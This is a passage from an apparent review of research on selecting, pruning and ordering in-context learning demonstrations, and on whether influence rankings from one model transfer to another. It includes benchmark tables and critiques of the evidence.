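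It is less clear that influence is responsible for the smaller gains. On RTE, the classifier used to compute the scores was right only 57.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its influence scores can hardly contain much information about which examples teach the task, yet the three Llama models still gained about 1.4 points over random choice. A control that chooses examples at random but balances the classes would show how much of that gain comes from class balance. On CoLA, the problem is instead that the classifier reached 82.8%, higher than any of the four language models with any of the prompts, so a user could just use the classifier.

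M.S. and colleagues also compared examples from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. With 32 examples from CoLA, accuracy was 73.0% for the top, 71.8% for the middle and 64.3% for the bottom. The scores were evidently better at identifying bad examples than at picking the best among the others. Llama-2-7B was both the source and the target model, so the comparison does not test transfer.

They argue that an example in a sparse region of the embedding space has more influence because no similar examples can replace it, and that this influence should transfer because the example is probably unusual for other models too. They present this as plausible and acknowledge that they didn't study in depth why influence functions improve in-context learning. InfICL's weak result on Subj in *DETAIL*'s comparison is another reason for caution.

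### Reusing rankings between tabular models

Benihaddadene and colleagues tested transfer between models on tabular data. They computed query influence with TabICLv2 or TabDPT and used the same ranking to prune contexts for TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, whose internal representations they never read. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the data sets.

| Target | Ranking | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
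|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | random | 59.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 56.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| TabPFN-3 | TabDPT | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | random | 60.4 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | TabDPT | 60.4 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 63.1 |

With half the rows removed, the pruned contexts scored 5 to 8 points higher than randomly pruned ones. The paper claims a gain of more than four points over the full context, but this holds for only three of the four pairs of models. The gain for the fourth pair, TabDPT and TabPFN-3.5, is 2.7 points. Unlike the GPT-3.5 test, this one compares the pruned contexts with the full one, so it shows that pruning raised accuracy on the target model.

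Most of the gain appears after removing only 10% of the rows. Deleting so few correctly labelled rows seems unlikely to add 3 or 4 points, so the contexts probably contained flipped labels, as in the paper's other pruning tests. The paper doesn't state this for the transfer test. Pruning can also raise balanced accuracy by changing the class proportions, and reporting them would help to rule this out.

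If wrong labels explain the result, both sources should produce similar gains, because both are used to find the same errors. The gains are similar, with TabICLv2 ahead by 0.7 to 1.5 points throughout. The low faithfulness of query influence on TabICLv2 is also consistent with this explanation.

The test didn't include a ranking computed on TabPFN-3 itself, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost by using TabICLv2's ranking instead. The loss would be very small if TabPFN-3's own scores raised its accuracy to 66%, but if they raised it to 75%, the transferred ranking would miss most of the available gain.

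### How much comes from relevance

In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to choose examples for larger models, including GPT-3 and Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on code. They scored candidate examples one at a time by putting each in the prompt with a training question and measuring the probability that GPT-Neo gave to the known answer. They then trained a small retriever to find high-scoring examples for new questions, whose answers are unknown.

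The task in the Break data set is to split a question into an ordered list of simple steps. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on 1,000 questions for GPT-J, an open model, and Codex, which the researchers could access only through a paid API.

| How the examples were chosen | GPT-J | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| By word overlap with the question | 26.7 | 24.5 |
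| By a retriever trained on GPT-Neo's scores | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| By a retriever trained on the target's own scores | 33.6 | 29.3 |

Word overlap, which involves no language model, accounts for most of the improvement over random choice. GPT-Neo's scores add about 5 points. Replacing them with the target's own scores adds 2 points for GPT-J and nothing for Codex, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On GPT-3, the same retriever beat the best alternative by 4 to 8 points on three data sets.

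Relevant examples are unusually helpful in this task because models copy the structure of their examples. On MTOP, a dataset for translating spoken commands into nested queries, GPT-Neo's output had the same structure as one of the examples in 84.5% of cases. It was right in 71.6% of those cases and 23.4% of the others. An example with the right structure should help any model that copies in this way.

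The small gain from the target's own scores doesn't prove that models react alike. The retriever's only input is text, so it can learn that a certain kind of example suits a certain kind of question, but it probably doesn't reproduce many of GPT-Neo's idiosyncratic reactions to particular examples. This may be a good reason to use a retriever instead of applying an open model's raw influence scores, which include those idiosyncrasies.

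### Examples that identify the task

In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) looked for examples that make the task itself clear, rather than examples relevant to one query. For each task, they added ten new tokens to the vocabulary of GPT2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and trained only the embeddings of these tokens to represent the task. They then scored each labelled example by the probability the model gave to the task's tokens following it.

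Four examples chosen this way gave a 12.5% relative improvement in accuracy over randomly chosen examples, averaged over eight data sets and eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters. They also improved accuracy for GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA. When the researchers replaced the trained tokens with random words, the selection did no better than chance, so the gain depended on the tokens' training.

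The researchers also tried maths problems from GSM8K, with worked solutions in the examples. This table gives accuracy on 200 problems.

| Target | Random examples | Chosen with GPT2-XL | Chosen with Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.4 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.0 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2 | 52.9 | 54.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76.5 | 80.4 | 81.2 |

GPT2-XL solved only 7.3% of the problems, even with trained tokens, yet the examples it selected raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 3.9 points. A source model evidently doesn't have to be good at a task to select clear examples of it.

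In the table, examples chosen with Llama 2 7B beat those chosen with GPT2-XL by 3.4 points on Llama 2 7B itself, but by only 0.8 to 1.4 points on the other models. Some of the advantage therefore seems to disappear when the target model changes. With 200 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

The highest-scoring maths examples contained more step-by-step deduction, and the highest-scoring film reviews were longer and more complex, sometimes with a "but" in the middle. These are properties of the text, which may be why the choices transferred. Wang and colleagues also suggest that similar pretraining data helps, because the GPT-3 model in their cross-family comparison gained the most. But in Rubin and colleagues' test, using GPT-Neo's scores hurt Codex no more than it hurt GPT-J, even though only GPT-J shares GPT-Neo's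 training data. So shared data may help, but it doesn't seem to be required.

Choosing demonstrations by similarity can fail to help when every candidate already shows the right task. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose five of 20 demonstrations per task for a simulated robot's context. The robot succeeded in 55.5% of episodes with random sets of five and 55.7% with the five most visually similar demonstrations. The researchers also scored demonstrations using the measured success of 60 random sets. With the five highest-scoring demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 66.4% of new episodes.

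Removing the worst demonstrations accounted for little of that gain. Drawing five at random from the 15 outside the bottom group raised success by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. In a pool without obvious defects, much of the benefit may therefore come from finding the best demonstrations, and a method that mainly detects errors would not find them. The researchers scored and used the demonstrations on the same robot model, so it is unknown whether the best ones would also be best for another model.

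### Order and other reactions

The order of demonstrations is the clearest case of information that doesn't transfer between models. Reordering them adds no errors and leaves each one as relevant as before, so any change in accuracy comes from how the model processes the sequence. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding of almost no correlation between two GPT-3 models' rankings of different orders, and *DETAIL*'s failure to improve GPT-3.5 by reordering correctly labelled prompts.

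Lu and colleagues also checked whether a simpler pattern carries over, such as putting the negative examples before the positive ones. They ranked all six patterns of two positive and two negative labels and again found no consistent agreement between models. The result for the GPT-3 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger model's ranking on SST-2 depended on very small differences. The large drop between two GPT-2 models is stronger evidence.

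To fix this, they chose the order using the target model itself, without labelled queries. The model first generates new texts in the style of the examples. The user then tries each order on these texts and keeps the one that produces the most even spread of predicted labels, because bad orders often make a model give nearly everything the same label. This raised the average accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method works through an API, but an even spread is the wrong goal when one class is much more common than the others.

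Wang and colleagues found that the order of their chosen examples mattered little, except on one data set. They suspect that the content of the examples carries most of the information about the task, while the order mainly reflects quirks of one model. If so, a user could choose the examples with an open model and then test different orders on the closed one.

The evidence that the *choice* of examples depends on the model is more mixed. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning* that one random selection beat another on Llama-2-7B and lost to it on Llama-2-13B. But they drew new examples for every test query, so the score for each selection is an average over many different prompts. Two such averages should be almost equal on any model, and noise could easily reverse their order, so the experiment is only weak evidence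 that the choice depends on the model.

Peng and colleagues' selection method takes the 30 examples most similar to the query and keeps those that make the query's text least surprising to the target model. Averaged over seven data sets, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 71.2% with random examples, 76.1% with the most similar ones and 77.9% after this extra step. The last 1.8 points came from a step that used the target model, but they didn't test whether another model's rankings would have worked as well. The gain was larger on Subj, where accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%.

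Nguyen and Wong found that seven models rarely agreed on the most helpful examples. This also suggests that transfer is limited, but it doesn't contradict the successful transfers. Two models can disagree about the best ten examples in a pool of 400 and still both do well with either set. Choosing a better-than-average prompt requires much less agreement than ranking every example correctly.

Estimating leave-one-out effects requires more agreement between models. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates how much each piece of a context contributes to a large model's answer. Some versions delete pieces and run a smaller "proxy" model in place of the large one. Smaller proxies agreed less well with the large model. The method uses no surrogate regression that could explain the disagreement, so this is fairly direct evidence that models react differently to the same deletion. Another version first uses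 the proxy to discard some of the pieces. The same approach would suit demonstrations. An open model could remove the clearly bad ones, and the user could measure the rest on the target model.

### Closed models since 2025

The closed target models in these studies are GPT-3, Codex and GPT-3.5. None was released in 2025 or 2026, so it is still unknown whether scores from an open model would improve prompts for a current closed model.

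It is also unclear whether current models need demonstrations at all. The InfICL results include prompts without examples, which gives some idea of the effect of model size. The table shows accuracy averaged over CoLA, RTE and SST-2.

| Model | No examples | 8 random examples | 8 examples chosen by InfICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.8 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.6 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
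| Llama-2-70B | 82.4 | 83.4 | 87.4 |

Random examples added only 1 point for the largest model. On SST-2, they lowered its accuracy from 93.1% to 89.2%, while chosen examples raised it to 94.8%. A strong model may therefore benefit from good examples even if it gains little from examples in general. All three models come from one family and date from 2023, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

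Li and colleagues' study of prompt order gives a rough limit on the gain from better selection of demonstrations in newer closed models. The accuracy of GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, varied by about 2 points between random sets of demonstrations. If the variation is roughly normal, the best of ten random sets would be about 3 points better than the average set, and part of that difference would be measurement noise. Better selection could help more when prompts contain many wrong labels.

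Demonstrations are probably still most useful when they give the model information it couldn't otherwise have, such as a company's own categories or an unusual output format. The Qwen-3 models that Akata and colleagues tested improved with more examples of an unknown function. For a familiar task like sorting film reviews, it makes sense to run 200 labelled queries with and without the demonstrations before computing any influence scores. If accuracy is about the same, deleting all the demonstrations saves more than pruning them.
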